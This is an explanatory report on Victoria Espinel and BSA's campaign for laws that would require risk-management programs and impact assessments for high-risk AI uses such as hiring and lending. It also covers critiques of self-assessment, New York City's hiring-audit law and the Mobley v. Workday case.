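# Victoria Espinel and BSA on impact assessments and risk management for high-risk AI

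## Who Espinel and BSA are, and how the proposal took shape

Victoria Espinel is the chief executive of BSA, a Washington-based trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. It was called BSA | The Software Alliance for years and is now the Business Software Alliance. Since 2021, BSA has asked governments to require companies to examine their artificial intelligence (AI) systems for possible harm when those systems help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Espinel presented a fuller version of that request to a US Senate subcommittee on September 12, 2023, in her testimony for a hearing titled *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. BSA's members build and sell AI systems, so the law she asked for would apply to them too.

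### Espinel and the companies she speaks for

Espinel came to BSA from government posts in intellectual property. According to her official BSA biography, *Victoria A. Espinel*, she was the first chief US trade negotiator for intellectual property and innovation in the Bush administration and the first White House "IP Czar" under President Obama. She also served on the federal National AI Advisory Committee and chaired its international working group. She was still a member when she testified to senators in 2023, but she stated in a footnote that she was appearing as BSA's chief executive, so her testimony is an industry position.

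BSA has grown along with the business use of AI. It had 21 members when Espinel testified on AI in 2017 and 39 in September 2023, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP and Workday. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter to a Colorado Senate committee, lists 44 members as of May 5, 2026, including the language model developers OpenAI and Cohere. OpenAI had joined by January 2026, when the news service MLex named it as a member in *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*.

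BSA's documents are less clear about which members sell AI for hiring or lending. Espinel's 2023 testimony included an annex with 17 examples of members' AI products, many of which support business decisions. For example, Walgreens uses a Databricks platform to forecast demand and move medicines among nearly 9,000 pharmacies, and a trucking company uses Oracle software to spot failing tires. None of the 17 is used to decide on job applications or loans. The closest are Workday Learning, which recommends training courses to employees, and Splunk software that TransUnion, a consumer credit reporting company, uses to monitor its website for unusual activity.

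The annex is a showcase, so the gap is weak evidence about what members sell. BSA's lobbying suggests that some of their products are used in such decisions. In the 2026 Colorado letter, Meghan Pensyl, a policy director at BSA, objected that developers of business software often cannot know how a customer "made a consequential decision". BSA would have little reason to object if customers never used members' systems that way.

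### What the main terms mean

BSA uses "high-risk" to describe a use of AI rather than a kind of technology. In 2023, Espinel applied the term to systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to physical places of public accommodation, such as hotels. It doesn't cover software that organizes digital files or predicts the fonts in a template. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a company uses it to reject job applicants, but not when the company uses it to sort invoices.

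A developer is a company that designs, codes or produces an AI system. A deployer is a company that uses one. Espinel gave the example of a bank that uses AI to make loan decisions. A company that builds a system for its own use is both.

An impact assessment is a company's own written review of the harms its AI system could cause and the steps it has taken to reduce them. It is part of a risk-management program, which consists of the company's own standing policies, staff roles and procedures for finding and reducing the risks of its AI systems.

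### 2017: a request for open data and trade

Espinel first testified to the Senate about AI on December 12, 2017. In that testimony, *Digital Decision-Making*, Espinel (2017) asked Congress to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which would make non-sensitive government data available to the public. She also asked for trade rules that let data cross borders freely, including in the talks then under way on the North American Free Trade Agreement, and for investment in research, education and job training. She summed up her aim as "a flexible policy framework" and proposed no new duties for companies that make or use AI.

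She did raise fairness, telling the senators that people might ask whether AI systems treated them fairly and without improper bias, and that companies that build and deploy the systems would have to provide meaningful information about how they work. But she said the technical tools and company procedures for doing so were still being developed, and that what people expected would vary with the context. On her account, there was not yet a method that a legislature could require. She also thought AI might reduce prejudice by making human decisions "more accurate and less biased".

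### 2021: a guide to bias and a call for laws

BSA then worked with its member companies for a year on a guide to finding and reducing bias in AI systems, which it published as *Confronting Bias* on June 8, 2021. BSA used "AI bias" to mean that a system "systematically and unjustifiably" produces worse outcomes for members of particular demographic groups.

Much of the guide lists the ways bias can enter an AI system, ordered by the stages of the system's life. Bias can enter with the choice of what to predict. Hospitals used a system meant to find the patients in most urgent need of care, but its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Because minority patients had historically had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the system put healthier white patients ahead of sicker minority patients. Bias can also enter with the data. A British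 medical school trained an admissions system on its own past decisions, which had disfavored women and racial minorities, and the system reproduced the pattern. An input that seems harmless can also introduce bias. Owning a Mac, for example, may help predict whether a borrower repays a loan, but it also correlates closely with race. A system that passed its tests can still become biased later, when a company uses it on a different population or for a purpose its developer never intended.

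BSA therefore argued for regulating the process instead of setting a fixed standard for the product. There is no agreed test of fairness that a system could pass once and for all. BSA cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and added that no system can satisfy all of them at once. Reducing bias against one group can increase it for another or lower overall accuracy. So a company has to choose a measure that suits the system, record its reasons, and keep checking after release. That calls for a risk-management program, which in the guide consists of a governance structure inside the company and a repeatable process for impact assessments. More than 50 "diagnostic statements" break the process into specific tasks for designing, developing and deploying a system.

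BSA already divided responsibilities between companies in its 2021 guide, though this division later became much more prominent in its lobbying. It distinguished developers, deployers and "end-users", the individuals (often a deployer's employees) who oversee a system in operation. It expected the developer to do most of the work when every customer receives the same finished model, and the deployer to do most of it when the developer trains a custom model on the deployer's data. BSA offered this as a rule of thumb and warned that many of the responsibilities could not be assigned in the abstract.

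The guide was voluntary, but in a press release the same day BSA called on governments to require private companies to perform impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI, the only duty it proposed. The trade publication AIwire reprinted the release as *BSA Releases Framework to Confront Bias in AI and Calls for Legislation* (2021). In it, Espinel said it was time for industry to work with policymakers "to pass legislation to address risks of AI bias".

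Over the next two years, BSA's staff repeated the proposal in slightly different forms. Aaron Cooper, then BSA's vice president for global policy, presented it to a House task force on AI on October 13, 2021, in written testimony attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. He recommended requiring companies to perform assessments before deploying high-risk systems. His three other recommendations concerned civil rights and consumer law, international alignment, and privacy and security.

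Three months later, BSA used weaker language. Christian Troncoso, a senior policy director, wrote to the White House science office on January 13, 2022 that its planned AI Bill of Rights should "encourage" organizations to perform assessments (BSA, 2022). The wording may differ only because the science office cannot pass laws. BSA returned to firmer language in 2023. In March it published a paper on the distinction between developers and deployers, and in August it published *Impact Assessments*, which supported "legislative requirements" for both kinds of company.

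### September 2023: three demands

Espinel then made the case herself twice in two days. On September 11, 2023, *Fortune* published her article *America leads the world in AI* (2023), in which she argued that Congress could set basic rules against known risks without waiting to understand everything about AI. She named one specific duty, the impact assessment. She also wrote that makers of business software had been calling for US legislation for "nearly two years", which fits the date of Cooper's House testimony better than that of the June 2021 press release.

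The next day's Senate testimony went further. Guides such as BSA's had moved the debate forward, Espinel told the subcommittee, but "they are not enough, and legislation is needed". Her message to Congress was "Do not wait." The law she proposed would require companies to do three things:

1. establish risk-management programs to find and reduce risks across their AI systems;
2. conduct impact assessments every year for high-risk uses;
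3. certify publicly that they have met these requirements.

Espinel was asking for more than BSA had in 2021. BSA's guide had recommended a risk-management program, and she now wanted the law to require one. Cooper had asked for an assessment before deployment, while Espinel wanted one every year. She also asked for public certification, which was in neither the 2021 press release nor Cooper's recommendations. This was the least developed of the three proposals. She wrote that her testimony would focus on the other two, and she did not explain what a certificate should contain, who would check it or what would happen if it were false.

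In another respect the proposal became narrower. The 2021 guide left companies to judge whether a system was high-risk by weighing its effect on people, its setting, the degree of human oversight and the type of data. It gave transportation as one example of a setting where harm could be severe. Espinel's 2023 list covers only decisions about a person's eligibility for something. A legislature can write such a list into a statute much more easily than a set of factors to weigh, but the list leaves out software that controls a vehicle, which could well count as high-risk under the guide.

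Espinel's underlying concern was much the same as Cooper's two years earlier. She asked for rules to address "the potential for bias" in high-risk uses, and her account of how bias arises, with the hospital system as its main example, closely follows Cooper's. She added urgency about what other countries were doing. The European Union expected to finish its AI Act by the end of the year, Japan was leading work on common standards among the G7 countries, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. Espinel argued that the United States would have a stronger voice in those discussions if it had a law of its own.

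### The economic argument

Espinel argued that the law would be good for business. Companies in every industry want to use AI to grow, she said, but they will buy only AI they trust. In her view, a law that makes developers and deployers deal with risks would create that trust and so spread the use of AI, and the countries where it spreads most widely would gain the most growth and jobs. To show what was at stake, she cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would reach nearly $200 billion a year worldwide by 2025 and a McKinsey forecast that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year in value.

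These figures measure the possible size of the market, but they are not evidence that a legal requirement would enlarge it. Espinel did not compare places or industries with and without such a requirement. Her closest evidence was from surveys, which found that Americans looked forward to AI doing chores and repetitive work but worried about it making important decisions about people's lives. This shows public unease about high-risk uses, but not that businesses were holding back from buying. Espinel described consumers and companies as already relying on a wide range of AI services.

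The benefits she described also don't match the law she proposed. Her examples of AI at work were a lighter seat bracket for cars, longer-range weather forecasts for water managers and better stock control in pharmacies. None of these decides anyone's eligibility for anything, so none would need an impact assessment under her proposal. Her argument therefore holds only if rules for hiring and lending software raise confidence in AI generally. They may, since one scandal over a biased hiring tool could make buyers wary of many other AI products. The argument is more convincing for the high-risk products themselves, because an employer or a bank that buys a biased system may face discrimination claims and has good reason to want proof that the developer checked for bias. As sellers, BSA's members would profit from buyers' confidence.

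### Espinel's statements since 2023

Espinel repeated the case to a House subcommittee on October 18, 2023, in *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*. She said voluntary guides were still "not enough", and this time she asked for a federal privacy law as well as rules for high-risk AI. BSA's biography of her lists no testimony or articles after that month.

Two later statements in her name deal with other questions. On March 20, 2026, in BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), she welcomed a White House framework for national AI legislation and urged Congress to pursue "Preemption with Precision". Preemption means federal law overriding state law, and BSA wanted a national law that still left the states some room. On June 2, 2026, in a statement from BSA (2026), she supported an executive order on advanced AI models for cybersecurity and praised the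 order's voluntary approach. She did not mention impact assessments in either statement, so she neither renewed nor withdrew her 2023 demands.

From 2024 on, the record of the proposal comes from BSA, mostly through statements by its staff. Axios (2024) reported that BSA's agenda for that year again asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Inside AI Policy's *BSA Supports AI Impact Risk Assessments* (2025) quoted a February 2025 statement by Heather Curry, BSA's head of state advocacy, who called assessments "critical tools" against bias. Curry was responding to a California bill, and by then BSA was making most of its case in state legislatures.

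## How risk-management programs and impact assessments would work

Under Espinel's proposal, a company would first decide whether it is using AI in a high-risk way. If so, it would examine the system for possible harms, using policies and staff roles it had already set up. Critics mostly object to the company doing all of this itself.

### Which uses would trigger an assessment

Espinel limited the duty to decisions about eligibility for things like jobs, loans and housing because those decisions affect "important life opportunities". A bank's loan-scoring system would need an assessment, but software that fills in common forms for a person to check later would not.

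The word "determine" is hard to apply to the many systems that score or rank people but leave the final decision to an employee, and Espinel did not say whether such systems determine anyone's eligibility. BSA's 2021 guide said that a system that advises a highly skilled professional probably poses less risk than a fully automated one, but that having a person involved does not remove the risk. Several later state bills raised the same question about such systems, because they covered only tools meant to be the "controlling factor" in a decision.

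The company would make the first judgment about whether a use is high-risk. If it wrongly treated a hiring tool as low-risk, it would not do an assessment, and a regulator would have none to request. The risk-management program would be a partial safeguard, since Espinel wanted it to cover risks "across AI systems" and its staff could check how the company classifies each use.

### Who does what inside the company

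Most of the detail about these programs comes from the 2021 guide. BSA recommended written policies that set out the company's goals, its procedures at each stage of a system's life, and benchmarks for checking that staff follow them. It suggested dividing the work among three teams:

- a product team of engineers, data scientists and subject experts, which builds the system;
- a compliance team, including lawyers, which oversees whether the product team follows the company's policies and carries out assessments;
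- a governance team, ideally led by senior managers, which maintains the policies and oversees the whole process.

People who did not help develop a system should review its test results. Reviewers also need training, resources and a clear way to raise problems with executives. For a high-risk system, senior leaders should see the assessment and make a "go/no-go" decision.

If a reviewer found that a résumé-screening tool rejected too many older applicants, this arrangement would let the reviewer bypass the product manager and take the problem to someone who could stop the launch. Without that option, the reviewer might only be able to document the problem.

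It is unclear how much of this the law would require. BSA said companies "may" split the work among teams, depending on their size and the systems they build. In her testimony, Espinel called for policies, personnel, and cooperation between developers and compliance staff, but she did not ask Congress to require separate reviewers or an executive decision. A law based only on her testimony could allow a much weaker program than the one in the guide.

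### What an assessment involves

BSA wrote in its August 2023 paper that the purpose of an impact assessment is to identify potential risks, quantify the possible harm and document what the company did to reduce it. Under the 2021 guide, companies would do this work throughout the life of a system.

At the design stage, staff record what the system is for, who will use it, how someone might misuse it and whom it could affect. They choose a measure of fairness and explain the choice. They also record where the training data came from and compare its demographic makeup with that of the population the system will serve.

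During development, staff look for inputs that correlate with traits such as race or sex. BSA gave the example of a lender that considers using income and shoe size to judge creditworthiness. Both correlate with gender, but only income is reasonably related to the ability to repay a loan, so the lender could justify using income but not shoe size. Staff then test the system's accuracy and error rates for different groups and record any changes they make as a result.

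Before release, the company works out who will respond if the system fails, whether it can safely switch the system off, and how it will notice when real-world data starts to differ from the training data. If a risk remains, the company records why it considers the risk acceptable.

The second purpose, estimating the size of the harm, is the least developed. BSA told companies to document how they will measure each harm, but it offered no common scale and no level of harm at which a company must stop. If two companies found the same gap in error rates, one could delay its product while the other released it with an explanation. BSA wanted this flexibility because systems differ so much, but the flexibility also makes a poor decision harder for a regulator to challenge.

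BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, which it filed with a US Commerce Department agency in June 2023, propose that companies do an impact assessment before launching a system and every year afterward. Companies would also update the assessment if the system's purpose or type of input data changed materially. The contents would differ for developers and deployers. Companies would keep the assessments confidential, though regulators could request them during an investigation. BSA argued that companies would examine their systems less thoroughly if they had to publish the results.

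Instead of publishing its assessment, a company could "self-certify" that it had completed one. This helps explain the public certification Espinel asked for three months later. If she meant the same thing, the public would learn that an assessment had taken place, but not its results.

### How the NIST framework fits in

Espinel said companies could build their programs on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers a company's policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's purpose and setting, "measure" covers its testing, and "manage" covers the response to the risks that staff find.

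BSA compared its 2021 guide with NIST's initial draft of the framework. For each practice in the guide, it noted whether NIST's draft had a comparable practice, had one that needed more detail, or had none. The table shows one task from each function.

| Function | Task in NIST's draft | Matching task in BSA's guide | Change BSA requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Executives take responsibility for decisions to develop and deploy AI systems | Leaders approve the policies and make "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems | State both of these duties explicitly |
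| Map | Staff consider whether data is available, representative and suitable | Staff check the data for historical bias | Explain what makes data suitable |
| Measure | Staff measure accuracy, reliability, bias and other qualities | Staff test the system for bias and record the results | None for this task |
| Manage | Staff plan how to monitor the system after release | Staff check whether new data differs from the training data | Mention this kind of drift |

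BSA's framework and NIST's draft covered many of the same topics, but BSA's was more specific about data. BSA also complained that the draft contained no specific practices for reducing risks, such as adding data about groups that a dataset underrepresents. After NIST issued the final version, BSA compared the two frameworks again and by June 2023 had reported "significant alignment" between them. A company that already followed BSA's framework would therefore have done much of the work that NIST recommends.

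Congress could make a voluntary framework part of a legal duty in two ways. It could make the framework itself mandatory, as it is for federal agencies in cybersecurity. Espinel pointed out that agencies, unlike companies, have had to use NIST's cybersecurity framework since 2017. Or Congress could require every company to have a risk-management program and accept NIST's framework as one way to meet that duty. Espinel's description of the AI RMF as "one way" to establish a program fits the second approach better. A company using the framework would show a regulator its records under the four functions, and NIST could update its guidance without Congress amending the law.

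It is hard to decide when a company has followed the framework well enough. In a passage that BSA quoted, NIST's draft described the framework as "not a checklist nor a compliance mechanism to be used in isolation". The government can tell its own agencies to follow loosely worded guidance, but a company facing a penalty could fairly ask what exactly it had failed to do. Espinel did not propose a test for deciding this.

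### The hospital algorithm

Espinel's main example of what can go wrong was the hospital system that used past healthcare costs to predict patients' need for care. The evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Espinel said the system was meant to find patients in need of urgent care, but the researchers said it was meant to find and help patients with complex health needs. They found that among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

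An assessment could have caught the error at the first step, when staff write down what the system is for and what it predicts. A reviewer who saw medical need listed as the purpose and cost as the prediction could have asked whether the same illness leads to the same spending for every group.

Testing could also have caught the problem, but only with the right test. Checking whether the system predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients might have found nothing wrong, because it had learned to predict costs. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with separate evidence of how sick the patients were.

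A company could therefore complete the paperwork accurately and still miss the bias. It could record the system's purpose, describe its data, choose predictive accuracy as its measure of fairness and report good results for both groups, even though the system favored healthier white patients. To find the error, someone had to question whether cost was a fair substitute for need.

### Should companies assess themselves?

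Critics doubt that a company will ask such questions about a product it wants to sell or use. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, said in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* that a company assessing a system it develops or deploys may have a conflict of interest, unlike an impartial outside auditor.

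*Regulating Robo-Bosses* (Scherer, 2024) proposed an alternative for hiring tools, based on standards that CDT had written with civil rights and workers' groups. A government agency would license the auditors and approve their methods. Auditors would have to be independent of every company that built or used the tool. They would examine it before its first use and at least once a year afterward. The developer and the employer would be jointly responsible for the audit, so neither could blame the other for missing information.

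Scherer also wanted auditors to check more than whether a tool selects some groups less often than others. They would look for barriers to disabled applicants and for inputs that stand in for race or another protected trait. They would also test the tool's validity, meaning whether it measures someone's ability to do the job. In the hospital case, a validity check would have tested whether the system measured medical need. Scherer thought a law with weak checks could be worse than no law, because it would suggest that some kinds of discrimination matter less.

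Consumer Reports (2024) and 14 other groups, including CDT, proposed similar rules in a letter about a California bill. They wanted auditors with no financial or personal conflicts of interest and no recent ties to the company that might affect their judgment. Companies would have to give the auditors all relevant information and could not restrict their work. The auditors would keep full records for the enforcement agency to review.

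The groups wanted to keep impact assessments but have independent auditors carry them out. A New York bill takes the same approach, defining an impact assessment as "an evaluation by an impartial auditor". A legislature could accept most of Espinel's process but change who performs the assessments.

Workday, a BSA member that sells human resources software, defended self-assessment. When The Record asked how the public could hold companies accountable without independent audits, a Workday spokesperson called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and said state agencies would oversee compliance with the California bill. Critics replied that such agencies lack the staff and often the expertise to do this. In an earlier report, which BSA quoted in its June 2023 comments, Workday and the consultancy Access Partnership argued that assessments were practical because they did not depend on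 technical standards, which were still "nascent".

Espinel did not discuss outside audits in her Senate testimony, but in earlier comments BSA had opposed making them mandatory. It said the field was "not mature enough". Auditors had too few agreed standards for measuring AI systems and no professional body to enforce ethical rules, so a company could choose the auditor with the most favorable methods. BSA also warned that audits could expose trade secrets and personal data, and could create security risks if auditors had access to the system.

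The lack of standards was a serious problem for auditors in 2023, but it affects self-assessment too, because employees who review a system have no agreed benchmark either. A company might also pick a lenient employee, just as it might pick a lenient auditor. BSA's answer was several layers of internal review, which would help catch careless mistakes but would not remove the company's interest in the result.

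The confidentiality argument is weaker. In the same comments, BSA noted that business customers often require software companies to obtain security certifications, and that outside audits are common in cybersecurity. Those audits can also involve sensitive information, so confidentiality alone does not rule out an outside review. BSA acknowledged that safeguards were possible but said they could take significant resources.

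BSA's call for Workday's kind of assessment is also based on experience in other fields. Many privacy laws already require impact assessments, which shows that companies can carry them out, but neither Workday nor BSA offered evidence in these statements that the assessments reduce harm.

### Evidence from New York City

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring algorithms since July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. Employers that use a covered tool must have it audited every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated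 a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no passing score.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, only 267 of those employers had open jobs in the city, and the students found 14 audits among them, or about 5%.

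These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover or using no tool at all, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

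The published audits had problems too. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, analyzed 116 audits published through early November 2024. Many lacked demographic data or used test data questionably, and some did not explain how they had combined data. Most reported no ratios below 0.8, but the researchers showed that the ratios could often fall below that level once they accounted for applicants whose race or sex was missing.

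The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years, which DLA Piper summarized in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the accused employer.

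The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells these audits, the agency agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

This record is weak evidence about the quality of impact assessments, because the city's audits are much narrower. They compare selection rates by race and sex but do not test whether a tool measures the right thing. An independent auditor is little help when the law requires such limited checks. Comparing selection rates might have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm, because that method does not account for how sick the patients were.

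BSA's proposal would let companies make the first decision about whether the law covers them. Companies would not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders could not check them, and regulators would see an assessment only if they asked for it during an investigation. An agency that waits for complaints would have little reason to ask, because most applicants cannot see how an algorithm treated them. New York's problems came to light partly because employers had to publish their audit results, which researchers and the comptroller could then check. BSA opposed that requirement, arguing that publishing low selection rates might discourage people from applying.

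## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

When one company builds an AI system and another uses it, each has only part of the information needed to assess it. BSA therefore wants the law to give the two companies different duties. In her 2023 Senate testimony, Espinel set this as one of two conditions for any law. BSA had argued for it that March in a short paper, *AI Developers and Deployers*.

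### The argument for separate duties

BSA bases its division of duties on what each company knows. A developer can describe the data it used to train a system and the limitations it found, but it usually can't see what happens after another company buys the system. The deployer knows how its staff use the system, what results it gives and whether anyone has complained.

The two companies can also change different things. A bank can't redesign software it bought, and the software's developer has no authority to make the bank's staff double-check rejections. BSA concluded that the law should give each duty to the company able to carry it out. If a law required a developer to monitor loan decisions it never sees, the developer could only guess at what those decisions were.

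BSA said that these differences "generally" hold. They can vary because they depend partly on contracts. For example, a developer could require its customers to report their results, or a customer could refuse to buy until it had seen the developer's tests. Legislators could also order companies to share what they know.

The argument is about who should do a task, which is separate from who should pay when someone is harmed. A law could require a bank to monitor its loan decisions and still hold the developer liable for a flaw in the software.

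### What each company would document

In the March 2023 paper, BSA called the developer's review a "design evaluation" and the deployer's an "impact assessment". By August it called both impact assessments but kept the same list of contents for each.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is intended for | What the deployer intends to use it for |
| Limitations | Known limitations | Not listed |
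| Risks | Known, likely and specific high risks, and steps taken to reduce them | The same |
| Training data | An overview | Not listed |
| Testing | A summary of how the developer evaluated the system before sale | A summary of how the system is evaluated, "if applicable" |
| Openness | Not listed | Transparency measures, including notices to people the system affects |
| After release | Not listed | Monitoring and safeguards for users, "if applicable" |

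The lists follow the argument closely, since each company would record what it is in a position to know and both would have to consider risks. If a bank used a system for something its developer never intended, comparing the two statements of purpose would reveal the mismatch, but neither list requires either company to show its document to the other.

The words "if applicable" also weaken the deployer's duties. A bank might decide it didn't need to evaluate a system because the developer already had. BSA did not say when a deployer would need to do its own evaluation, although its argument depends on deployers checking what developers can't see.

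### The comparison with privacy law

BSA pointed out that privacy laws in the United States, Europe, Asia and Latin America already divide responsibility in a similar way. They distinguish "controllers", which decide how and why to use personal data, from "processors", which handle the data on the controllers' instructions. For example, a shop that collects customers' addresses is a controller, and the company that stores the addresses for it is a processor.

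The comparison with data controllers and processors shows that lawmakers can write two sets of duties and that companies can work with them. It helps less in deciding what an AI developer's duties should be. A processor follows its customer's instructions, but a developer is more like a controller in that it often chooses the training data and decides what the system will predict before it has any customers.

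The privacy laws that BSA cited in August 2023 also require controllers, not processors, to conduct impact assessments. A legislature that copied those laws exactly, treating developers as processors, might not require developers to conduct assessments. BSA wanted developers to conduct them too, so its proposal goes further than the comparison supports.

### A bank that buys loan software

In BSA's main example, a developer sells a bank a system that sorts loan applications. The developer knows about the training data and how certain features work, but it never deals with borrowers. The bank decides which loans to approve, so BSA considered it "best positioned to assess the fairness of its lending practices".

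Suppose the system ranks applications and puts people with gaps in their work history near the bottom. The bank's staff are busy and reject most low-ranked applications without reading them closely. If more women than men have taken time off to raise children, the bank may turn down many women who would have repaid their loans.

Before the sale, the developer could have seen that the system used gaps in employment. If its data recorded borrowers' sex, it could also have found that women had more gaps, and checked whether people with gaps missed more payments. But it could not have known that the bank's staff would treat a low ranking as a rejection.

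The bank could find that out afterwards by comparing rejection rates for men and women, if it had that data, and by asking experienced staff to review a sample of the low-ranked applications. It could then require staff to read every application properly, which would help even if nobody knew why the system had ranked some of them low.

Finding the cause would be harder, because the bank might see that it was rejecting more women without knowing whether the reason was the software, its own lending rules or a difference in applicants' incomes. Someone would have to combine the developer's knowledge of the system with the bank's records of who applied and who repaid to tell these apart. If 50 banks used the software, each might have too few cases to rule out chance. The pattern might be obvious in their combined results, but the developer would have those only if the banks shared them.

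BSA recognized part of this problem in its June 2023 comments. It said developers should give deployers the information "reasonably necessary" for an impact assessment, such as the system's capabilities, known limitations and guidelines for use. Deployers would monitor the system and have a way for people to raise problems. BSA did not say that deployers should report those problems to the developer. Without such reports, the developer in this example might sell the same ranking method to another bank.

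### Cases that are hard to divide

A company that both develops and deploys a system is the easiest of the difficult cases. BSA gave the example of a cybersecurity company that builds software to monitor network traffic and uses it on its own platforms. Such a company should complete both lists, and it can't blame another company for missing information. But no customer questions it before a sale, so its assessment may get less scrutiny.

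Some companies both develop and deploy the same product. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, an account by Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood of a 2026 ruling. As a deployer, Workday can therefore see how it uses the tools itself, but not what happens at other companies.

Retraining is harder to classify. If the bank retrains its loan software on its own past decisions, it has arguably "produced" a new version and become a developer. BSA's definitions set no threshold for how much retraining is enough, and its 2021 guide had only a rule of thumb for custom models.

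In 2023, BSA said that when a company retrains an open-source model, the original developer should be responsible for testing, risk assessment and documentation up to the model's release, and the deployer for its use. This is sensible for the original developer, which can't follow every copy of a model that anyone can download and change. However, it doesn't settle who is responsible when a software company retrains the model and sells it to a bank. The software company had no part in the original training and doesn't make the bank's loan decisions, but its changes could introduce bias.

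The timing of assessments creates another gap. A bank could retrain its software on newer loan records without changing the system's purpose or the type of data it uses. BSA's proposal would not call for a new assessment immediately, even if the system began to rank people very differently. The annual assessment might catch the problem, but only after the bank had used the retrained system to make decisions for months.

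Duties are hardest to divide for general-purpose models. Suppose a company releases a language model for writing and answering questions, and an employer later uses it to rank job applicants. BSA defines high risk by use, so the model's developer might reasonably not have done an assessment for hiring. Another company that built a hiring product on the model could do one. But if the employer typed its own instructions into a chatbot, no developer would have tested the system for ranking applicants.

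BSA answered that deployers decide "when and how" to use such models and should be responsible for that use. This gives the employer a good reason to be careful, but it also leaves responsibility with a company that may know almost nothing about the model's training data. A developer could help by testing for common uses such as hiring, or by forbidding those uses in its contracts, but BSA's two lists require neither.

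### Whether customers would bear too much of the risk

Customers may already be liable for software they can't fully examine. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quoted a lawyer's earlier warning that under the federal government's approach "the employer will be liable for mistakes made by third-party vendors". That risk comes from current discrimination law, not BSA's proposal, but BSA's division of duties could add to it because, if something went wrong, a developer could point to the customer's duty to monitor the system. In 2026, Colorado legislated on how to share liability.

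A large bank can hire statisticians to check the AI systems it buys. A small employer may have nobody who can do this, and it may hire too few people to measure differences between groups reliably. BSA responds that developers should share information, which would help with missing data but would not give the employer the expertise it lacks. The phrase "reasonably necessary" is also open to dispute, and BSA's examples of what to share do not include test results for different groups.

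BSA's members are largely developers, who would benefit from a rule that makes customers responsible for how they use a product. Its argument therefore needs careful examination, but that interest does not make it wrong. A bank, for example, knows more than its software supplier about its own loan decisions. BSA also asked for a new legal duty on developers, which a group concerned only with protecting them would have little reason to request.

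### *Mobley v. Workday*

A developer may influence decisions more than the bank example suggests. BSA said the developer in that example "does not select which loan applications are approved". But if a product ranks candidates and staff rarely look beyond the top of the list, the ranking largely determines who is chosen. When many companies use the same product, one flaw can also disadvantage the same person at each of them.

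A lawsuit against Workday raises this issue for hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. Federal judge Rita Lin let much of the case continue in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). According to the ruling, Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, including once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

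Mobley alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. He claimed both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Taylor (2025) noted that he did not sue the employers. Workday argued that federal employment discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor.

Lin disagreed in her July 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*. She reasoned that the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and that a company can become an agent when an employer hands it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in those decisions instead of just applying rules that employers had set. In her view, it did not matter that software rather than a person did the work.

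She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that buy it don't know. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor could not be liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin said that if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product would have no part in deciding whom to hire. She rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency because he had not shown that it found candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

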